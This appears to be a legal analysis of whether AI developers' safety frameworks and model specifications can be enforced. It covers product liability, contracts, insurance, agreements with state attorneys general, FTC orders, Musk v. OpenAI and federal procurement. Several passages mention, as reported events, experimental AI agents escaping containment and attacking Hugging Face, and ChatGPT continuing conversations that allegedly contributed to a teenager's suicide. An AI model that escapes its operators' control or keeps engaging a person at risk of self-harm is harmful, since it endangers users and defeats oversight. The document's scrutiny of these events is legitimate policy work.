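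If a developer tightens its model specification after a death, plaintiffs in California's state courts may be able to use the new version as evidence against it. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed jurors in a strict liability case to hear that a manufacturer had improved its design after an accident. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence when a claimant offers it to prove a defect.

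### OpenAI's defence and the stage of the case

OpenAI denied liability in its answer of November 2025, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards. The company also wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot.

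OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger than its argument about the terms of service. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and anyone could have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT. ChatGPT's referrals to help are relevant evidence that it often followed its specification. The family answers that ChatGPT mentioned help but kept talking, as the Spec instructed.

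At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with similar suits in California's state courts and paused the suits until a trial judge could take over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions such as discovery, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. The legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. As of early December, no court appears to have held a trial in *Raine* or ruled on its Model Spec theory, so the family's allegations remain unproven.

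### Stated limits and warnings

A manufacturer in California must warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer's documents describing its model's weaknesses can help prove that it knew about them.

The Raines rely on two OpenAI publications from August 2025. In one, the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on avoiding self-harm instructions in conversations of several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100%. The lower score suggests that single questions were a poor test of a product that people talk to for hours. It does not show how often GPT-4o failed in real conversations about self-harm, because the result depends on which conversations the testers chose.

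On the day the family sued, four months after Adam died, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company said it had learned this "over time", which may help the family argue that it knew before his death.

A warning also has to reach the people in danger, and few parents read system cards or model specifications. ChatGPT displayed a general notice to check important facts, but this did not warn anyone about emotional dependence or failing safeguards. A prominent warning about long conversations would have helped OpenAI defend the failure-to-warn claim. It would not necessarily have defeated the design claim, because a warning generally does not excuse a company from adopting a safer design that was reasonably available.

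### Express warranty

William Greenman, whose case established strict liability in California, was injured by a power tool that its maker's brochure described as solidly built. The court held that the jury could treat the brochure's statements as express warranties. Under section 2313 of California's Commercial Code, a seller makes such a warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about goods that becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". The buyer only has to prove that the goods were not as the seller described them, without showing carelessness or a defect.

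OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes parts of the Spec as "public commitments", which would help a claimant. But the Model Spec as a whole describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and does not guarantee that they will. A published test score is closer to a warranty if the company used it to sell the product.

A claimant would face other problems. The Code covers goods, and a subscription to an online chatbot looks more like a service. Free users have not bought anything. Some California courts do not require buyers to prove that they relied on a seller's statement, but a claimant who had never seen the specification would struggle to show that it was part of the bargain. The usual clause offering a service "as is" is less of an obstacle, since the Code does not let a seller cancel an express warranty with a disclaimer that contradicts it.

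Express warranty is therefore more useful to a business that asked about a model's behaviour before buying than to a family like the Raines.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

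That may be a sensible way to train a capable model, but it makes some departures from the specification harder to prove. A transcript may be enough to show that a model broke a rule against enabling self-harm. To show that it took too little care, the claimant needs a standard for how much care was enough, and probably an expert witness, though the developer can hire another expert who disagrees.

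The change is smaller than the new headings suggest. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec still requires models to respect firm safety boundaries, and much of what OpenAI removed was guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

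Some additions to OpenAI's Model Spec could even help claimants. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. A model that treated each message from a suicidal user in isolation would arguably depart from that guidance. Under the Spec, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it had never considered such consequences.

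OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That weakens a manufacturing claim, because OpenAI can say it did not expect today's models to match the text. It could strengthen a warning claim if the gap involves a danger that OpenAI has not told users about. The change does not affect *Raine*, which depends on the versions in force before Adam's death.

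### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a person's device or in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, but a substantial later modification may bring an older model under the new rules.

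Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so lawyers may repeat the argument from *Garcia* about whether the software or its words caused the harm.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they did not use for professional purposes. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its repairs.

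A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users and whether it can keep learning after release. A model specification can raise expectations, since a developer that publicly bans some behaviour gives people a reason to expect that the model will avoid it. Vague wording does not lower expectations in the same way, because the test is what the public is entitled to expect, not what the company promised. Releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

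The directive does not require courts to separate manufacturing defects from design defects, so the randomness of language models is less of a problem. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators under the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held that if a group of such devices has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A claimant could argue that a model with an abnormally high rate of dangerous answers is defective for the same reason.

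Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them in two ways. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a language model, that might include test results, training guidelines and internal versions of the specification. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

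- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

A model specification is voluntary, so violating it does not count as breaching a mandatory requirement. Violating the AI Act might count, if the court accepts that the duty breached was a product safety requirement. The specification is more useful for showing an obvious malfunction. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A claimant could cite a specification's rule against encouraging self-harm to argue that a chatbot that encouraged it had malfunctioned just as obviously.

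The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence. Its terms of service cannot exclude its liability to injured people.

The directive also lets a claimant ask the court to presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. This could help claimants suing the developer of a language model, because even the developer often cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer.

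## Private contracts, insurance and agreements with attorneys general

A business that buys access to a model can ask to make the developer's safety framework part of the contract. If the developer then breaks a promise in the framework, the customer can sue for breach of contract without showing that the developer was careless or deceived anyone. Developers' standard terms do not include this, and few customers are large enough to insist on it.

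### When a contract takes in another document

*Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a California appeals court decision, states the test for incorporation by reference:

1. The contract must refer to the outside document clearly and unequivocally.
2. The reference must come to the other party's attention, and that party must agree to it.
3. Both parties must know the document's terms or be able to find them easily.

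A framework published on a developer's website easily meets the third condition. Most contracts fail the first because they never mention the framework or mention it only as background. For example, "the developer maintains a safety framework" only states a fact. To create a duty, the contract needs wording such as "the developer shall comply with the framework in Schedule A."

Douglas Shaw, the claimant, bred strawberries at the University's Davis campus. He had signed a patent agreement that mentioned the University's patent policy, which then gave inventors half the net royalties. The University later reduced that share and tried to apply the new rate to him. The court held that the old policy had become part of his contract, so the University could not cut his share without his consent.

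Shaw won because his contract fixed the policy as it stood when he signed. Many commercial contracts instead refer to a document "as updated". Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that requires software sellers' customers to accept "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. If a developer promised to follow the current version of its safety framework, it could remove a commitment to outside testing and then skip the test without breaching the contract.

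A promise that one side can cancel whenever it likes may be illusory, meaning that it commits that side to nothing and a court will not enforce it. Courts often avoid this result by reading limits on cancellation into the contract. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. By analogy, a developer could still weaken its framework but might have to warn customers first.

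Fixing one version of a framework in a contract also has a drawback, because frameworks go out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 leaves the safeguards for models at its highest level, "Critical", to a later update. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI had put the hacking abilities of its Astra model at that level by September 2026 without updating the framework. A customer whose contract fixed the 2025 text could have invoked its commitment to stop further development at that level. But if OpenAI carried on, the text would have given the customer no specific safeguards to enforce. The best solution is probably to fix one version as a minimum and allow the developer to make only changes that improve on it.

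### What OpenAI and Anthropic put in their terms

OpenAI's main contract with businesses is its Services Agreement. The version in force in May 2026 dated from December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, incorporated the company's usage policies, its service terms and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing".

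A customer would have only a weak argument that those last words cover the Preparedness Framework, even though it is a written policy. OpenAI published the framework to the public and did not provide it to customers as part of a sale, and a catch-all phrase is hardly a clear and unequivocal reference. The documents named alongside that phrase are mostly rules for users. In the terms OpenAI used in 2024 for government sales through a reseller, the usage policies appear under the heading "Restrictions", in a list of things the customer will not do.

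Anthropic's terms work the same way. When it sells to US agencies through a reseller, Anthropic lets customers and their users use its services only if they comply with its Usage Policy. Anthropic's legal page lists the documents whose changes it will announce to customers by email, including the commercial terms, the Usage Policy and the list of supported regions. The Responsible Scaling Policy is not among them, and neither company's standard terms appear to name its safety framework.

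Both companies know how to make a document binding on themselves or on others. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which governs how OpenAI handles personal data for its business customers, "is incorporated into" the Services Agreement. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to maintain a detailed list of safeguards, which forms part of their contracts. A cautious customer would want similar terms from OpenAI.

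An entire-agreement clause also helps keep a framework out of a contract. Under such a clause, the written contract replaces anything the parties said or promised before. ConductAtlas found one in OpenAI's business terms in August 2026, so a customer who read the Preparedness Framework before signing cannot easily claim that it was part of the deal. But the clause does not excuse fraud. In *Riverisland* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that a written agreement does not stop a party from proving that it was tricked into signing by a promise the other side never meant to keep.

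The second is a disclaimer, in which the developer offers its service "as is" except for a few stated warranties. Software contracts commonly warrant that the service will match its documentation. A customer might argue that a system card counts as documentation because it describes what a model does in tests, but the developer would answer that the word means technical manuals. A customer can avoid this dispute by defining "documentation" in the contract to include the system card.

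### A clause that would bring a framework in

A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for something like this:

> The Developer's Safety Framework, version 2, attached as Schedule A, is part of this Agreement. The Developer shall comply with Schedule A for every model it uses to provide the Services. A later version replaces Schedule A only if it is at least as protective or the Customer agrees in writing. The Developer shall report any material breach of Schedule A to the Customer within five days. Schedule A prevails over the Developer's online terms. After a material breach, the Customer may terminate this Agreement and recover prepaid fees.

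The sentence about online terms is necessary because OpenAI's *Service Terms*, updated in November 2026, override the customer's agreement if the two conflict. The duty to report matters because a customer normally cannot see whether a developer ran a test. The clause covers only models that serve the customer, so it would not have applied to the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. A customer worried about a developer's internal experiments would have to ask for the contract to cover them, and would probably meet more resistance.

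Suppose a shipping company pays a developer $3 million a year under this clause. The framework promises that outsiders will test each model before release, but the developer skips the test. An AI agent then deletes the company's delivery records, costing the company $20 million. To recover that sum, the company must prove that it lost $20 million, that the test would probably have prevented the loss, and that both sides could have foreseen such a loss when they signed.

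Even then, the company may get much less. Developers' commercial terms usually exclude lost profits and cap damages at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, here $3 million. The sample clause does not lift the cap, so the company would have to negotiate an exception.

If the developer skips the test and nothing goes wrong, the company has lost little or nothing, so damages will be small. Its practical remedies are to cancel the contract and reclaim its prepaid fees. The parties could also agree in advance on a fixed payment, such as $250,000 for each skipped test. California courts generally enforce such terms between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when they signed.

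Many of these disputes would never produce a public ruling. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 require binding arbitration, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. An arbitrator could decide that a developer had broken its framework, and other customers might never hear of it. According to the same summary, the terms also let Anthropic suspend a customer's access over a security or compliance problem without liability.

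### Why outsiders rarely can sue

The people whom an AI accident hurts will usually not have signed anything. They can sue on someone else's contract only as third-party beneficiaries. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required such a person to show that:

- the contract would in fact benefit them
- a motivating purpose of the parties was to give them that benefit
- letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and what the parties reasonably expected.

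The claimant was a worker who blamed her employer's payroll company for underpaying her. She lost because the employer had hired the payroll company for its own convenience, even though accurate pay also helped its staff. The shipping company's customers would have the same problem, because they benefit from a well-tested agent but the company asked for the tests to protect itself. Commercial contracts also often state that nobody else may enforce them. The parties can instead give outsiders the right to sue, as a hospital might want for its patients, but a developer would charge for that or refuse.

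Promissory estoppel rarely helps a bystander harmed by an AI agent, because the bystander has usually not relied on the developer's framework. Even an outsider who did rely on it may recover only the cost of that reliance. In *Kajima v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a builder wrongly denied a public contract could recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not its lost profit.

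### Insurance

Insurers also rely on what companies tell them about safety and can refuse to pay if it was untrue. They have become wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion has to buy separate cover or bear the losses its chatbot causes.

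Insurers that sell separate AI cover can require proof of safety first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. If an insurer covers only certified agents, a company whose customers demand insurance has to meet the standard, even though it is voluntary in law. An insurer also has more reason to be careful than the certifiers that California's SB 813 would have created, because it has to pay for the damage if it certifies a dangerous agent.

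A company that misdescribes its safeguards when applying for insurance could lose its coverage. California's Insurance Code lets an insurer rescind a policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed, if the applicant made a false statement that mattered to the insurer's decision. The rule covers "affirmative or promissory" representations, so it can apply to a promise about future conduct as well as a statement about the present. The insurer does not have to prove fraud.

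The closest precedent is from cybersecurity. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its insurance application that it protected important systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used this protection only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed within weeks to give up the policy, so the case ended without a ruling on the allegation.

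An AI company could make the same mistake by attaching its safety framework to an insurance application and then not following it. A policy can also make coverage depend on keeping the safeguards in place. In *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*, the insurer of a California hospital group paid about $4.1 million to settle claims over leaked patient records, then sued to get the money back. The policy excluded losses from failing to maintain the security measures described in the application. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2015 without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because the insurer had not first tried the out-of-court process that the policy required.

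Insurance therefore gives a company a strong reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but the penalty for misdescribing them can fall on the people the company has injured. If an insurer rescinds the policy of a small developer that cannot pay its own debts, those people may get nothing. The largest developers' cover is also small relative to the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. By comparison, SB 53's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of damage.

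### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

Public officials can also bargain for safety promises. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. In October 2025 both agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

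Unlike a public pledge, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) involves something given in exchange and a party entitled to performance. Its main safety terms vary considerably in how easy they would be to enforce.

| OpenAI's commitment to California | In Delaware's announcement too? | Could the state prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits | Yes | With difficulty, since it would need evidence of the directors' reasons |
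| A safety committee of the nonprofit's board keeps a right of approval over safety decisions and can halt a release | Yes | Yes, if the company overrode the committee, but not if the committee stayed passive |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings | Yes | Easily |
| Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Yes | Easily |
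| OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" | No | With difficulty, since almost any measure might count |
| The company reports publicly every year on progress towards its mission | No | Easily if no report appears, with difficulty if the report is thin |

The memorandum does not incorporate the Preparedness Framework. It mentions "applicable risk thresholds" only to clarify that the committee may stop a release that those thresholds would allow. The committee has no duty to stop a release that the thresholds forbid. Because the memorandum has an entire-agreement clause, California could not easily claim that the framework's other promises are part of the memorandum.

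The California and Delaware texts cover one voluntary document, at least partly. In the OpenAI Charter of 2018, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a responsible rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The California text commits the company to publishing the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is firmer and lists the company's use of those principles as a commitment. Both refer to the Charter by its web address and not by date, which could lead to the same argument about versions that Shaw had with his university.

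California's memorandum with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing. But the nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may give up. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of those shares. This gives the Attorney General time to sue but no power to veto the change. The Delaware announcement includes a promise of advance notice of significant changes in governance, but it mentions neither a duration nor a penalty.

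The memorandum provides weak remedies. It sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and sets no penalty for a breach. Damages would be of little use, since California loses no money if OpenAI appoints a director late. The Attorney General would more likely ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI would face punishment for contempt only if it disobeyed that order. His agreement not to object to the restructuring relied on information that OpenAI said was accurate, and he reserved all his rights. If that information was false, he could argue that his consent no longer stands, though a judge would hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company.

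Members of the public probably cannot enforce the memorandum. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had promised the federal government to train and employ jobless people in East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the jobs did not appear. The California Supreme Court ruled that the government had meant the contracts to benefit the public but had not meant to give each resident a right to sue.

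Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is now a little evidence that it has. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and that its requests for more data had caused other delays, but he did not explain why.

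Not For Private Gain was more critical. By September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The group found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, or that anyone had told it about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI missed the deadline to name the director, California could prove a breach with a list of board members. A breach would be harder to prove in the case of the attack, because OpenAI could have made bad decisions about containment without considering profit. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the attack in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum.

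### How a consent order adds penalties

An FTC consent order can attach financial penalties to a company's voluntary promise. The FTC drafts a complaint, the company agrees to an order without necessarily admitting anything, and the agency invites public comment before making the order final. Even if the company paid nothing for first breaking its promise, each later violation of the final order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. The orders typically last 20 years.

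Facebook is the best-known example. In 2012 it settled charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid no penalty but accepted an order not to misrepresent how it protected their information. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order.

Suppose an AI developer had accepted an FTC order not to misrepresent how it monitors its models, then told the public for 100 days that monitoring was continuous when it was not. At $50,000 a day, the penalty could reach $5 million, and more if a court counted each misleading statement as a separate violation. The FTC would have to show only that the company had broken the order's terms, not that the claim mattered to customers, as it must in a first deception case.

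The FTC does not appear to have obtained such an order over a frontier developer's safety promises. States can reach a similar result through their own courts. In California, anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law risks a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation. The injunction Bonta seeks against OpenAI would therefore carry a penalty that the memorandum lacks.

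### Musk v. OpenAI

The most expensive attempt to enforce a developer's early promises ended without resolving whether they were binding. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, had abandoned its promise to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Elon Musk's claim that emails between OpenAI's founders amounted to an express contract. She let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). That was a ruling on the pleadings. Musk later dropped the implied contract claim and instead claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept the benefit of his money.

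Musk's other main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. In January 2026 the judge refused to decide the case without a trial. She held in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw, that a donor can sue to enforce the terms of a gift, even one that passed through an intermediary fund, and that the evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached any terms.

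Part of that evidence was Brockman's private notes, which Musk obtained through discovery. In November 2017, around the time Brockman and Altman were assuring Musk of their commitment to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they changed the structure three months later "then it was a lie". Few claimants will find such direct evidence about a safety promise. But outsiders could not have learned of the notes from OpenAI's public statements, which illustrates why companies fear discovery.

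Musk narrowed his case before trial, and only two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to the jury (Fortune, 2026). He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk had argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm openly in 2019.

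The jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, also note that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, correctly stressed that there was no finding on breach of trust, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December.

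Even a victory for Musk would have settled little about safety. The founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but the terms he said he attached to his gifts were that OpenAI stay open-source and nonprofit. A donor who wants a safety promise to bind a developer should put it in a written gift agreement. The donor should also watch for gradual changes, because if a developer openly weakens its commitments in steps, the time limit for suing may start to run years before the donor decides that the promise is broken.

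## Government procurement

The US federal government is one of the few customers large enough to change a developer's standard terms. It can put the same clause into thousands of contracts, and a vendor that lies about following the clause can owe three times what the government lost.

### How security guidance became a duty

NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes Special Publication 800-171, a list of practices for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its second revision has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in to a system. NIST cannot force private companies to follow them.

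Defence contractors have to follow the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 because a purchasing regulation directs Pentagon officials to include a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in most contracts. By signing, the contractor agrees to implement 800-171 on its systems that hold protected information, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and impose the same clause on subcontractors that handle such information. The clause names 800-171, so the contract incorporates it by reference.

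The clause normally requires contractors to follow the version of the NIST standard in force when the Pentagon invites bids. In May 2024, shortly before NIST published a third revision, the Pentagon told contractors to keep following the second. The Pentagon therefore controls when contractors' obligations change, unlike a customer that accepts a developer's safety framework "as updated".

Contractors also score themselves, starting at 110 and subtracting points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of −203. They post the result in a Pentagon database that officials check before awarding contracts. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been phasing in a certification programme that will require many contractors to have an outside assessor.

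### A score of 104 that should have been −142

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

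MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it acknowledged these facts and settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

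The consultant's report made the old score a much greater legal risk, because the company could no longer claim an honest mistake. But the case settled, so no court decided whether the false score was material.

### Materiality after *Escobar*

The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents alleged that the clinic's staff lacked the required licences and supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes that implied qualified staff had treated her.

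The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because of what it omits. A bill that describes specific services but hides that the company broke an important requirement can be a misleading half-truth. But the Court called the materiality test "demanding". The government cannot make every requirement material by labelling it a condition of payment, although the label is relevant. If officials pay in full knowing that a company broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence the requirement was not material.

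In a later case, a former employee alleged that the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne had misled the Pentagon and NASA about its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. Aerojet replied that it had told officials it was not fully compliant. In 2019 a federal judge in California, ruling on the pleadings, let the main claims proceed because the government might not have awarded the contracts if it had known how large the gaps were. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of trial.

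### A vendor that certifies its own framework

Suppose an agency pays an AI developer $1 million a month for access to a model. The contract requires the developer to follow version 2 of its safety framework and to certify on each monthly invoice that it has done so. In the framework, the developer promises that outsiders will test every new model before release. The developer skips the test for one model, supplies that model to the agency and sends six invoices with the certification.

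The certifications are false, and the developer's managers know it. The developer would probably argue that the missing test was immaterial because the model worked. That argument is weak if the agency asked for the test report before awarding the contract or had rejected other bidders for lacking one. It is strong if the developer disclosed the omission in its system card and officials read it and kept paying.

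A Pentagon contractor could also argue that the Pentagon did not care about safety promises. It could cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI, which has a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The government could reply that limits on how the military uses a model are different from tests of whether the model works safely.

The damages depend on how much less the untested model was worth to the agency. The table uses the 2025 penalty range of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim.

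| Value of the service without the test | Government's loss | Three times the loss | Penalties for six invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $0 | $0 | About $86,000 to $172,000 |
| 10% less | $600,000 | $1.8 million | The same |
| Nothing | $6 million | $18 million | The same |

Even the middle row exceeds the $1 million maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

A False Claims Act case is harder to prove when the framework is unclear. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the company actually believed, not on whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable reading that excuses it. If OpenAI had certified compliance with its Preparedness Framework to an agency while releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its internal messages about the disputed table would matter more than the table's grammar.

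The whistleblower provision may be the most useful part of the Act for AI safety, because an engineer at the company can see whether it ran a promised test, while an agency usually cannot. Developers that sell through a reseller can also be liable, because the Act covers a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim.

All of this depends on the contract naming the framework or the vendor making a specific statement about it to get paid. Current federal rules do not require either.

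### What agencies must ask AI vendors for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to use and buy AI. Its main memoranda are M-25-21 and M-25-22, both from April 2025, and M-26-04, from December 2025. M-26-04 carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has drafted its own clause.

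| Rule | Subject | What the vendor must supply | If the vendor or system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | How agencies use AI | Nothing directly, though agencies need information to test and assess high-impact systems | The agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet minimum practices |
| M-25-22 | How agencies buy AI | Information for those assessments, and notice of new AI features | Ordinary contract remedies |
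| M-26-04 | Large language models | An acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs | Termination, after which the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the system |
| GSA's draft clause of June 2026 | Government data that a language model processes | Documentation, with an exception for trade secrets | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem, then termination for cause and capped removal costs |

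An agency buying a language model must ask for something like a system card but need not ask for a safety framework. A false statement in the card could still support a False Claims Act case. M-26-04 also appears to tell agencies to make compliance with its neutrality principles material to payment, which would help the government prove materiality under *Escobar*, but it does not do the same for promises about bioweapons or escaped agents. The April memoranda do not cover national security systems, where a dangerous failure might matter most.

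GSA published the first version of its clause on 6 March 2026. It would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that it would also have overridden a vendor's commercial terms on AI, including terms the government had already accepted. Developers put their limits on use in those terms, so the draft could have removed safeguards as well as added them.

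Contractors objected, and GSA issued a narrower version on 17 June. It applies only to contracts in which a language model will process government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions to industry, including the trade secrets exception, the cap on removal costs and the chance to fix a breach. Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation from its existing regulation, according to Parker Poe (2026). GSA does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

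A contractor that breaches a federal contract also risks a bad performance review, which can keep it from winning later contracts. In serious cases, an agency can debar it from contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years.

### The limits that Anthropic would not drop

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about limits that Anthropic, as the vendor, had put on its customer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the negotiations.

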